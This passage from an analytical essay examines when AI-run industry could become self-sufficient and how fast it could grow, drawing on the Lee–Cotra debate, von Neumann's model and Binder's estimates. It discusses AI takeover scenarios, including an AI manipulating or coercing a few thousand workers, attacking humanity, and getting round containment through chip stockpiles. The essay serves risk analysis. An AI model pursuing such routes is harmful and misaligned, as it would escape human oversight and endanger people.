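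Lee and Cotra also disagreed about tacit knowledge, meaning the unwritten know-how of skilled workers. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable, and that an AI that learns quickly could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

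In Lee's example, the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them. In Cotra's forecast, AI systems would first work beside the experts for years. Her reply is therefore convincing for chip plants, where companies have a strong reason to collect the experts' knowledge, but less so for an obscure supplier of valves or solvents. Collier made a similar point about the incentive to automate the many components further up the supply chain.

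Lee also worried about work in awkward places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl through cramped spaces to connect cables, and deal with whatever goes wrong at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99 percent of each job and still need a person for the rest. If 10,000 remote sites each need a person for one hour in every hundred, the work adds up to only 100 full-time jobs, but 100 people can't be at 10,000 sites when something breaks.

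Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks. She compared them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text. The comparison is reasonable, but a robot has to be at the mine to work there, while a language model can answer a question anywhere in the world within seconds. Covering every site would take many robots, which brings back the problem of maintaining them.

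### Does anyone have a reason to automate everything?

Cotra's timeline depends heavily on the financial incentive to automate chipmaking. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and building more plants requires trained workers, who are in short supply. Automating their work would therefore let the industry expand as well as save on wages. Lee wasn't sure workers were the bottleneck. He assumed chip plants had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines, which takes the knowledge that is hardest to transfer. He agreed that new plants would be profitable and that companies would try to automate the tasks holding up production.

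The robot makers' plans suggest that they have a real incentive to replace expensive labour, but not to close the supply chain. He Xiaopeng expects to earn money from software and subscriptions, starting with robots that work in shops. Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, thinks robots have to make money in factories and warehouses to pay for further growth. A company that can buy a joint cheaply has no need to make one, just as RepRap owners bought their motors. If every supplier automated separately, the whole economy could still become self-sufficient without anyone intending it, but the least profitable jobs would probably be automated last.

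Cotra also mentioned a route without humanoids, in which very intelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would return to something like Drexler's replicators, with living cells as the model. Lee thought that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

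Several of these disputes rest on a disagreement about how much faster technology will advance once AI does the research. In her later post, Cotra wrote that AI might already be barely able to carry on AI research without people, and she expected it to reach that point within a couple of years. She expects this research to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. Lee's examples, Starship and Waymo, come from a period when human engineers did nearly all the work, so they may be a poor guide to the next ten years. But faster research doesn't remove the need to build mines and chip plants, or to test how long bearings last.

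Lee and Cotra both named evidence that would change their minds. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments of over 40,000 in half a year are some evidence of such a rise, but weaker evidence if most of the robots are small. Cotra said she would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and she wanted to see robots taking over more of the work of producing AI.

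### When AI needs only a few people

An AI would have to be completely self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but an AI could take control of the world well before it was self-sufficient. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and that they could manipulate or coerce some of those people into building what they lacked.

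She therefore proposed a weaker milestone in the debate, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The AI would know how to make chips, so the people would only need to do the manual work. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs are so scattered. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to go through the whole production chain, count the people it can't do without and track how that number changes.

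The fewer workers an AI-run industry needs, the harder it is for people to stop it by refusing to work. If an AI needed 40 million workers, about one person in 200 worldwide would have to work for it, and a general refusal could stop it. If it needed only 1,000, or one person in eight million, it could probably find them through pay, threats or sincere enthusiasm. Refusing also achieves less when the work takes no training, because the AI can replace anyone who walks out. For the next several years, the number of workers needed is probably a better warning sign than the date of full independence, because refusing to work could stop being effective before the industry can survive without people.

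Dependence on people doesn't guarantee that an AI would leave them alone, either. In 2026 Janne Korhonen published a toy model of an AI that damages the industry it depends on. As an invented example, suppose an AI runs on a million chips, a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, and its attack on humanity shuts down the chip plants. It would have half its chips left after about six and a half years, and would have to restart production before it had too few to run its robots. If that took a century, as in Yamakawa's estimate, it would have about 27 chips left. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to wait or to keep the workers alive. One that overestimated its robots might attack anyway and harm people before it eventually failed.

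## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could run the whole supply chain without people. How fast such an industry could then grow is a separate question. Von Neumann had found a way to calculate the answer before he lectured on self-reproducing machines. He presented a model of an expanding economy at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1937. An English translation followed in 1945.

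### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, started from the fact that industries depend on one another's goods, as when steelworks use machines that contain steel. He listed every process an economy could use, with the goods each consumes and produces in one period, and asked how fast all the quantities could grow if their proportions stayed the same.

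Suppose process i runs at intensity xᵢ, and at an intensity of 1 it uses up aᵢⱼ of good j and produces bᵢⱼ. The economy can expand by a factor α each period only if

α × Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

This period's output of each good has to cover the next period's larger needs. If an economy uses 100 machines and 100 tonnes of steel this year and produces 120 machines and 150 tonnes of steel, it can expand by only 20 percent, with 30 tonnes of steel left over. Moving some effort from steel to machines would raise the rate. Von Neumann proved that any list of processes has a single highest value of α, though several mixes of industries may achieve it. That value gives the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if all surplus output is reinvested.

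The model has no complexity threshold. A screw and a chip plant both enter it as goods that some process makes, so the economy it describes has already passed the copying and supply thresholds. If every process needed a vitamin part that no process could make, the inequality would hold only for α = 0, and production would stop when the parts ran out. Von Neumann pointed out that α can be less than 1, in which case even a fully closed economy shrinks.

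Von Neumann also assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit and that workers consumed only the necessities of life. The assumption about labour was a large simplification in the 1930s, but it would be much closer to the truth in an economy that builds its own workers.

### The balanced-growth equation

For an economy in which each industry makes one good by one method, the condition becomes

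x = Ax + (δ + g)Kx

- **x** is the list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- **A** is a table of the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- **K** is a table of the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of annual output. Its unit is years.
- **δ** is the fraction of the buildings and equipment that wears out each year.
- **g** is the growth rate.

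Output therefore goes to materials (Ax), to replacing worn-out equipment (δKx) and to new equipment (gKx). Nothing is left for people to consume.

With a single industry, the equation gives g = (1 − A)/K − δ. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment, and that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. Then A = 0.5, K = 0.5 years and δ = 0.1 per year, so

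g = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 per year

The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.9 years, or about nine months. Because growth compounds continuously as new equipment starts work, output rises by a factor of about 2.5 in a year, not by 90 percent.

If the same equipment ran for twice as many hours, K would fall to 0.25 years and output would double in four and a half months. If people instead consumed four-fifths of what was left after paying for materials, g would fall to 0.1 per year and doubling would take seven years.

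### Binder's estimate for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he published in 2026. The US government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder used the 2017 tables, which he divided into 398 sectors, and official figures for how much equipment each sector has and how fast that equipment wears out. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work but left production methods otherwise unchanged.

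The answer depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. Each entry below is a growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 (13 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
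| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| All 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Binder's central figure, in the third row, is 0.788 per year. He calls this level of use "emergency" because factories have run this way in wartime. He thinks a robot economy would probably do a little better, since robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but no factory could avoid downtime altogether.

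In his central cost estimate, he assumed that a robot body would cost $30,000. If it worked nearly all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumed that matching a human brain would take one petaflop per second (a million billion operations each second). On that assumption, a server and its share of the data centre, together costing $425,000, could replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each.

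The robot price is a guess about mass production, and the computing figure is much less certain. It comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The right-hand column therefore doesn't cover the worst case, but it shows why Binder isn't very worried about these costs. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive only roughly halves the growth rate, because most of the capital is in ordinary buildings and machinery.

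In an economy growing at this rate, construction rises from about 5 percent of output today to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only 2 percent.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. American factories depend on imported chips and machines, but Binder assumes that American industry could make equivalents by its own methods. The result is a growth rate for an industry that has already achieved closure, so it isn't evidence that closure is easy.

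### Construction, depletion and electricity

A factory produces nothing while it is being built. This delay matters little when an economy grows by 2 percent a year, but at 0.79 per year the economy would grow almost fivefold in two years, and the resources tied up in construction could have contributed to that growth. Binder found that an average delay of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment would lower the central rate from 0.79 to 0.48. With a six-month delay for buildings, the rate would fall only to 0.66.

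The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use the last materials just before they finish. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies an average delay of under three months. Most factories take one or two years to build.

Fast growth would also use up the best ores and oilfields. Poorer metal ores would slow growth very little. Binder estimated that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would require two or three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, he estimated, these increases would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the reserves.

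Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants require more capital for the same energy. With costs projected for 2030, the central rate falls to 0.50 using nuclear power and 0.45 using solar power with four hours of battery storage, a doubling time of about 18 months. The solar figure looks optimistic because Binder assumes the factories run day and night, and four hours of storage would not power them through the night.

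He combined moderate versions of these effects as follows, with each row adding to the one above:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, round-the-clock operation | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
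| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Chips are the most serious challenge to these figures. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that chip production probably has the longest delay of the feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own improvement. In Binder's method, a long delay only makes a good more expensive. An economy growing at 0.59 per year would be 3.3 times larger after two years, so waiting two years for a chip plant is equivalent to paying 3.3 times as much for it. If chip plants were 1 percent of all capital, the economy could easily afford this.

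That reasoning works only if spending more produces more chip plants. Chip-making relies on a few very specialised suppliers, and a table of 398 sectors averages each supplier's products with many others. A shortage of one kind of lithography machine would not show up there, although it could hold back every data centre. Binder's calculation is good evidence that the economy could pay for enough chips, but much weaker evidence that chip-makers could double their output every year.

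### Who would want all this output?

The last row of the table comes from a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In AI Frontiers, Binder gives a simpler version in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, along with its supply of consumer goods.

One objection is that nobody would keep building factories without customers for what they eventually make. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which would take less than four years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. After that, growth at this pace would need some other motive.

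He expects competition to supply it. If two countries start equal and can each grow at 0.80 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the second's output after two years. A government that fears its neighbour might keep building for that reason alone. This prediction about politics is plausible, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

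### Getting there from today's economy

The United States can't start growing at these rates on the day AI becomes capable enough, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Binder calculated the fastest route from the present mix of industries to the ideal one, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. On that route, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest important sector to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand.

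With no construction delays and equipment running round the clock, electricity and other utilities would take 2.4 years to double. With half-year delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

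The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the calculation, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent, and in about 12 years if they put in 0.1 percent. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the sector's own growth soon exceeds what investors put in.

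All of this assumes that machines can do every job. Binder argues that if some tasks are hard to automate, workers released from the other tasks can do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, that would take about five years, during which engineers might automate the remaining tasks.

The argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. If the remaining task takes 5 percent of today's workforce, but only 10 percent of people could be trained to do it in time, production could only double before it ran short of workers. Few people could quickly learn the jobs that Lee worried about, such as fixing unreliable chip-making machines, and retraining cashiers to do them would take years.

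### Faster methods and the energy limit

Today's factories are designed around expensive human workers, so a robot economy would have little reason to copy them exactly. In the third part of the series, Binder allowed production methods to change, but only to ones that exist or once existed. He arrived at a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

Some of the improvement comes from leaving out offices, canteens, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and Binder is most confident about this part. More comes from using cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years is a waste when the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten years. Older methods also help, because American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less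 capital per tonne of steel. If cheap robots can replace those workers, the 1947 mill can be the better one to copy. By Binder's measure, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947.

The estimates for cheaper equipment are weakly supported. Binder asked the AI model Claude how far engineers could redesign each type of equipment, and had no measurements to check the answers against.

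Delays also limit how much better methods can help. For an industry that would grow at rate r if new equipment started work immediately, a delay of τ years reduces the rate to the value of g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

With a six-month delay, r = 0.9 gives g = 0.65. Doubling r to 1.8 raises g only to 1.06. As an industry grows faster, it gains more from building quickly and less from making each factory more productive.

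In the fourth part of the series, Binder defines energy payback time as the time a power system takes to generate the energy needed to build it. The system's growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by this time, even if nothing else limits it. For a grid built from today's solar panels, he puts the payback time at 1.6 years, which limits growth to about 0.64 per year. An economy without offices and the like could grow at 0.48 per year at most on such a grid, compared with 1.15 on the present mix of fuels.

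He then designed a solar system for fast reproduction. The panel is a thin plastic film, held to the ground with steel staples and meant to last one year instead of 25. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Growth would be slower than this, because the smelters and factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and in such a fast-growing economy the average factory would be only a few weeks old. Allowing for this and for construction and transport delays, the power system could double in between ten days and a month.

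Nobody has built this system, and manufacturers don't yet make its type of solar cell on a large scale. Growth this fast couldn't last long on Earth. The world now uses 18 terawatts. By Binder's figures, iodine and caesium reserves would run short at about 100 terawatts, and panels covering all the land would produce about 6,000. Going from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at the 16 days per doubling he estimates for the long-distance design with storage.

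The calculation shows only that energy needn't prevent growth this fast. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer, and that they are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, appeared in May 2025, before Binder's series. Its account starts at an earlier stage than Binder's, with human workers, and continues to a much later one, with nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar describe the essay as a rough research note.

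In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human labour, much as in Cotra's milestone with cameras and earpieces. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run, and that twice as many people might do physical work once AI had taken over the office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output. According to Forethought's summary, this increase could happen within a few years.

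Ten is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. In his third part, Binder attributed only about a third of the productivity gap between factories to things that AI could plausibly fix. Either way, the gain happens only once, because AI advice doesn't create more workers.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar think the first doublings in this stage might take about a year. They reach this figure in two ways.

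The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could replace that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar thought better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which would cut the time to a year or less.

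The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But someone would also have to build new robot factories quickly, which lengthens the estimate to one to two years. Free AI labour in design and management might shorten it to about one year.

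Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure agrees with Binder's, but the two figures aren't fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the first method. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate than the essay does, putting initial doubling times "on the order of a few years".

Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more. In von Neumann's model, by contrast, the growth rate is constant because doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reaches a similar conclusion from economic models in which a larger economy produces more innovation as well as more goods. It adds that bottlenecks missing from these models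 might still hold growth back.

If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. Thirty doublings, roughly a billionfold increase, would take about six years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might do the same. They also extend the experience curves from today's 100,000 or so humanoid robots to the 100 trillion that 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could power. Their cautious estimate of the final doubling time is a few days, and their middle estimate is a few hours.

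Their most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, which no factory could achieve, so we can learn little from such a long extrapolation. The curves come from increases in production far smaller than a billionfold. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the curves also describe only robots, and that mines or power plants might improve more slowly.

A reader of Forethought's essay objected that making a solar panel takes a certain amount of energy, so a solar-powered factory can't double as fast as the essay suggests. Binder's fourth part largely supports this. His energy limit is compatible with a doubling time of weeks but not of a few hours, at least for an economy that stores power overnight and sends it long distances. He allows that nanomachines might double their energy supply in several days if they did everything where the sunlight falls.

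### From a possible rate to a forecast

Regulation could slow growth at any stage. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode with Binder, describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His tables suggest slower growth if permits delay construction. The two-year average delay for buildings gives a doubling time of about 17 months, before allowing for depletion or consumption.

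An outright ban would have a much larger effect. In AI Frontiers, Binder argues that no ban would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than the others. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But an automated economy would need the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make for now, so a ban might last longer than he expects if the countries where those companies operate agreed to it.

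In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post that shares the podcast, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Grilo is right, because the growth rates apply only if machines can do all the work, and the tables don't show when or whether that will happen. Lee could accept every figure in the series and still expect ordinary growth for decades.

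Binder describes the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. This leaves out the possibility that growth could be slow even if machines could do all the work, because their owners might choose to consume most of the output or governments might forbid the expansion.

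## Does passing the threshold make an AI-run industry hard to contain?

Von Neumann's complexity threshold might seem to mark the point at which a government can no longer enforce a ban on an automated industry's expansion, because only machines above the threshold can sustain their numbers without people building more. If so, complex replicators should generally be harder to contain than simple ones. We can test this on living things, some of which people have been trying to contain for centuries.

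### Measles, smallpox and the minimal cell

The measles virus has about 16,000 letters of genetic code, or 32,000 bits, and the minimal bacterium has more than 30 times as many. Yet the bacterium dies outside its laboratory broth, while measles still infects millions of people a year, six decades after the first vaccine.

Measles is harder to stop than smallpox was, although its genome is only about one-twelfth as long. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. People with smallpox usually became contagious only when they were visibly ill, which gave health workers time to vaccinate everyone around them. Measles is harder to stop because it spreads much more easily and is contagious for days before its rash appears.

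A virus can be so simple because it borrows most of the machinery it needs. *Theoretical Background*, the NASA study's chapter on theory, describes a virus that infects a bacterium by injecting only its DNA. The bacterium's machinery then reads the DNA and builds new viruses until the cell bursts. The NASA team compared this to the robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse, since in both cases almost all the complexity is in the surroundings.

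The team concluded that self-reproduction lies on a continuum. The fuse-inserting robot is at one end, an imaginary machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of randomly mixed atoms is at the other, and people are somewhere in the middle. The team estimated that describing 100 kilograms of random atoms would take about 10²⁸ bits, whereas human chromosomes hold about 10¹⁰ bits and our surroundings supply the rest.

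The continuum suggests that complexity might matter after all. As the team pointed out, a replicator with a longer program can probably reproduce from more disordered surroundings, so its opponents would have fewer supplies to cut off. But measles needs the extremely orderly surroundings of living human cells, and it can find them in eight billion people. A replicator that needs something elaborate but common can therefore be harder to cut off from its supplies than a more capable one that needs something rare.

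An AI-run company that can't make a single robot could spread in much the same way if it earned enough money to order robots from factories that people run. It would be far below von Neumann's threshold and could still expand for as long as suppliers accepted its orders.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

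A mirror bacterium's description would be exactly as long as that of the ordinary bacterium it mirrors. If one is harder to contain than the other, complexity can't be the reason, so comparing them is a cleaner test than comparing two viruses.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Stanford's *potential risks of mirror life* (2024) reports that 38 researchers argued in *Science* in December 2024 against ever trying. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years, and that no research group seems to be working on it. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material.

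Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, analyse the danger by comparing births with deaths. They imagine a mirror version of *E. coli*, a common gut and laboratory bacterium. It would divide more slowly than ordinary *E. coli* because the sugars it prefers are rare in nature. But it wouldn't starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on a suitable one at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre. It would also lose most of its natural enemies. Viruses that kill bacteria couldn't reproduce in it, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. Most of the receptors that alert an immune system wouldn't recognise it.

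As an invented example, suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide and die at the same rate of 1.0 per day, so their numbers stay level. If the mirror version divides at only 0.3 per day but dies at 0.1, its population grows at a rate of 0.2 per day and doubles every three and a half days. It eventually takes over the pond, even though it divides more slowly.

It is uncertain whether mirror bacteria's births would exceed their deaths. In tests of mirror molecules in one pond, researchers could still detect mirror DNA after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. But a whole cell would also face drying, heat and competition for food, and being a mirror image is little help against those. Some immune defences don't depend on handedness either. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, although the article discusses these doubts openly. The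 outcome would depend on food and enemies rather than complexity, which would be the same in both bacteria.

Von Neumann's threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for a replicator to be hard to contain. Measles is hard to contain although it can't reproduce without a host cell's machinery, and the minimal cell has its own machinery for reproducing but is easy to contain. Counting measles and its human host together would put them above the threshold, but the same reckoning would put every firm in today's economy above it too, so we couldn't use the threshold to identify which firms would be hard to stop.

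### A simple model of losing control

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a population of N units would grow at a rate g per year if left alone, and that people can remove at most R units a year. A unit could be a robot or a whole factory. Then

change in N per year = gN − R

If N is below R/g, people can remove units faster than the population replaces them. Above R/g, the population grows despite their efforts, and the gap widens. With R = 10,000:

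| Doubling time | Growth rate g per year | Control is lost above | Time to get there from one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.69 | 14,400 units | 14 years |
| One month | 8.3 | 1,200 units | 10 months |
| One day | 253 | 40 units | 5 days |

Complexity doesn't appear in the equation, so it can matter only by changing how fast the units multiply or how easily people can remove them.

The last column assumes the population starts from a single unit, as in an accident with nanomachines. An AI-run industry would be more likely to start large, because its owners would have built it up on purpose. If it already has a million units and doubles every year, it is about 70 times the limit when people first try to stop it. Removing 10,000 units a year would leave 1.986 million after one year instead of two million. People would have to remove 693,000 a year to hold the number steady.

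Cutting off the supply of a vitamin part, such as a chip that every new unit needs and the industry can't make, stops production once the stock runs out. Suppose an industry of a million units has no chips in stock, a tenth of its units wear out each year, and people remove another 10,000 a year. Half the units would be gone in six years, and all of them in 24. With enough chips in stock for three million new units, however, the industry would keep growing for almost two years and reach about 3.6 million units before it began to decline.

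The model also treats R as fixed, but it rarely is. Freitas and Merkle expect emergency services for nanotechnology to resemble those for fire, where the response scales up from a household extinguisher to fleets of aircraft as the fire grows. This works only if the equipment for the largest response already exists when the emergency starts. R could be very large for an industry with central power stations, since opening one switch might stop 100,000 robots at once.

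The NASA team considered raising R with machines that hunt other machines. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a reprint of the team's study, describes a "universal destructor" that would dismantle any foreign machine it met, store the parts and record what it learned. The team reasoned that a steady supply of destructors could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines reproduced. In the model, this works only if the destructors start before the population passes the limit.

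### Would people notice in time?

The proposals for containing nanomachines assumed that rapid copying would be easy to detect. Rapid copying of mines, factories and power stations would be even easier to detect. A copper mine is visible in satellite photographs, and a large aluminium smelter can use as much electricity as a city.

The alarm Freitas suggested, a warming of 4°C, would be useless for detecting the growth of industry. That much warming would take about 10,000 terawatts of extra heat, more than 500 times the world's current energy use. An industry the size of today's would have to double nine times to produce it. Electricity meters and shipping records would show the growth years earlier.

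A replicator can be hard to stop even after it has been detected. In a reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey objected to the implication that detection is the hardest part of dealing with grey goo, pointing out that people have long known about AIDS and wildfires and still find them hard to stop. Mirror bacteria could pose the same problem. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test for them, using light whose direction of polarization depends on the handedness of the molecules that emit it. People could use a good test to find the bacteria in a lake, but they would still need a way to remove them.

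Industrial growth poses a further problem for containment because most people would welcome it. A country whose steel output doubled in a year would look prosperous, whereas anyone would recognize a patch of grey goo as a threat.

Inspectors would also find some important facts much harder to see than the industry's buildings, including how close it is to making its own vitamin parts and what the AI systems intend to do with the factories. They could learn something about the parts from what the industry stops buying, because a robot maker that keeps growing but orders no more bearings has either a large stockpile or a new way to make them. Methods for monitoring the AI systems are still imperfect.

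### Factories stay where they are

A nanofactory's fabricators are safe partly because they can't leave the factory. Jacobstein wrote that a machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. A lathe is equally inert without electricity, and a steelworks can't blow away on the wind.

Still, industry doesn't need to be mobile in the way that grey goo does. Forethought points out that machines spread over many factories would probably reproduce together, rather than each robot copying itself. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought grey goo would be very hard to build because five abilities had to fit into one tiny package. An industry can keep them in separate places, with trucks moving things, refineries processing raw materials and a data centre holding the plans. The engineering difficulty that makes accidental grey goo so unlikely therefore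 gives no protection against a self-reproducing industry.

Spreading the work across many sites creates weak points, because trucks need roads and refineries need power lines. Someone who wants to stop the industry can look for the few links that many of the sites share. The industry could build spare links as a precaution, but these would cost money and slow its growth.

A fixed location also helps only the people who control the land. *Applications*, the NASA study's chapter on uses, retells Freeman Dyson's idea of an "egg machine" for developing countries. The machine would grow into a complete set of basic industries within a few years, but the maker's guarantee would hold only if the buyer kept people out of the area while it grew. People would know where the industry was, but for several years nobody would be there to check what it was building or shut it down.

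### Ore, sunlight and chips

Phoenix and Drexler wanted machinery that could use only purified chemicals. Heavy industry doesn't meet this condition, because its purpose is to turn ordinary ore into useful metal. Every continent has sunlight and iron ore, and no one could keep them from an industry that held enough land.

High-end chips are the nearest thing an AI-run industry has to an artificial vitamin, because so few companies can make them. Freitas and Merkle explain that a vitamin or broadcast design is safe because people can physically separate the replicator from something vital, whether or not it is biological. Containing the industry through chips therefore depends on whether people can keep chips away from it, and for how long.

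Jacobstein noted that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by limiting access to uranium and plutonium, but could not control mature nanotechnology that way because it would use carbon, which is everywhere. Advanced chips are currently more like plutonium in this respect, but they could become harder to control over time.

An AI system that needed chips could take them from existing data centres, cars and phones, which would count as a stockpile in the model above. It might also make chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines. Chip-makers can already draw fine patterns with a beam of electrons, though this is far too slow for mass production. An industry with cheap land and robots that work around the clock might use very slow equipment if it couldn't buy the fast kind. It would need a great many of these machines, and it would still have to make the pure chemicals and everything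 else a chip plant uses, so this would probably take years.

Cooper and Sweere similarly worry that anyone with the right skills could undo a mirror bacterium's engineered dependence on artificial nutrients. But in an AI-run industry, the skilled engineer would be part of the system that people are trying to contain.

### Where the instructions are kept

Robots that get their instructions from an AI in a data centre resemble the broadcast architecture, in which the machines store no plans of their own. Cutting the connection should stop them. Large AI models are easier to contain than small ones in this respect, because a model that needs a data centre can't run inside every robot.

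The proposals for nanomachines assumed that people would control the transmitter. If an AI runs the industry, each factory still gets its instructions from outside, but the AI sends them. The factories would follow instructions as the broadcast architecture was designed to make them do, but people would control the factories only as far as they controlled the AI.

A machine may continue to run after losing contact with its operators. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick in which a network of automatic factories keeps using up minerals after a war because the survivors have no way to tell the factories that the war is over. To avoid this, engineers could require a new permission every day, so that production would stop if no message came. This would make a factory much easier to contain than one that runs until it receives an order to stop.

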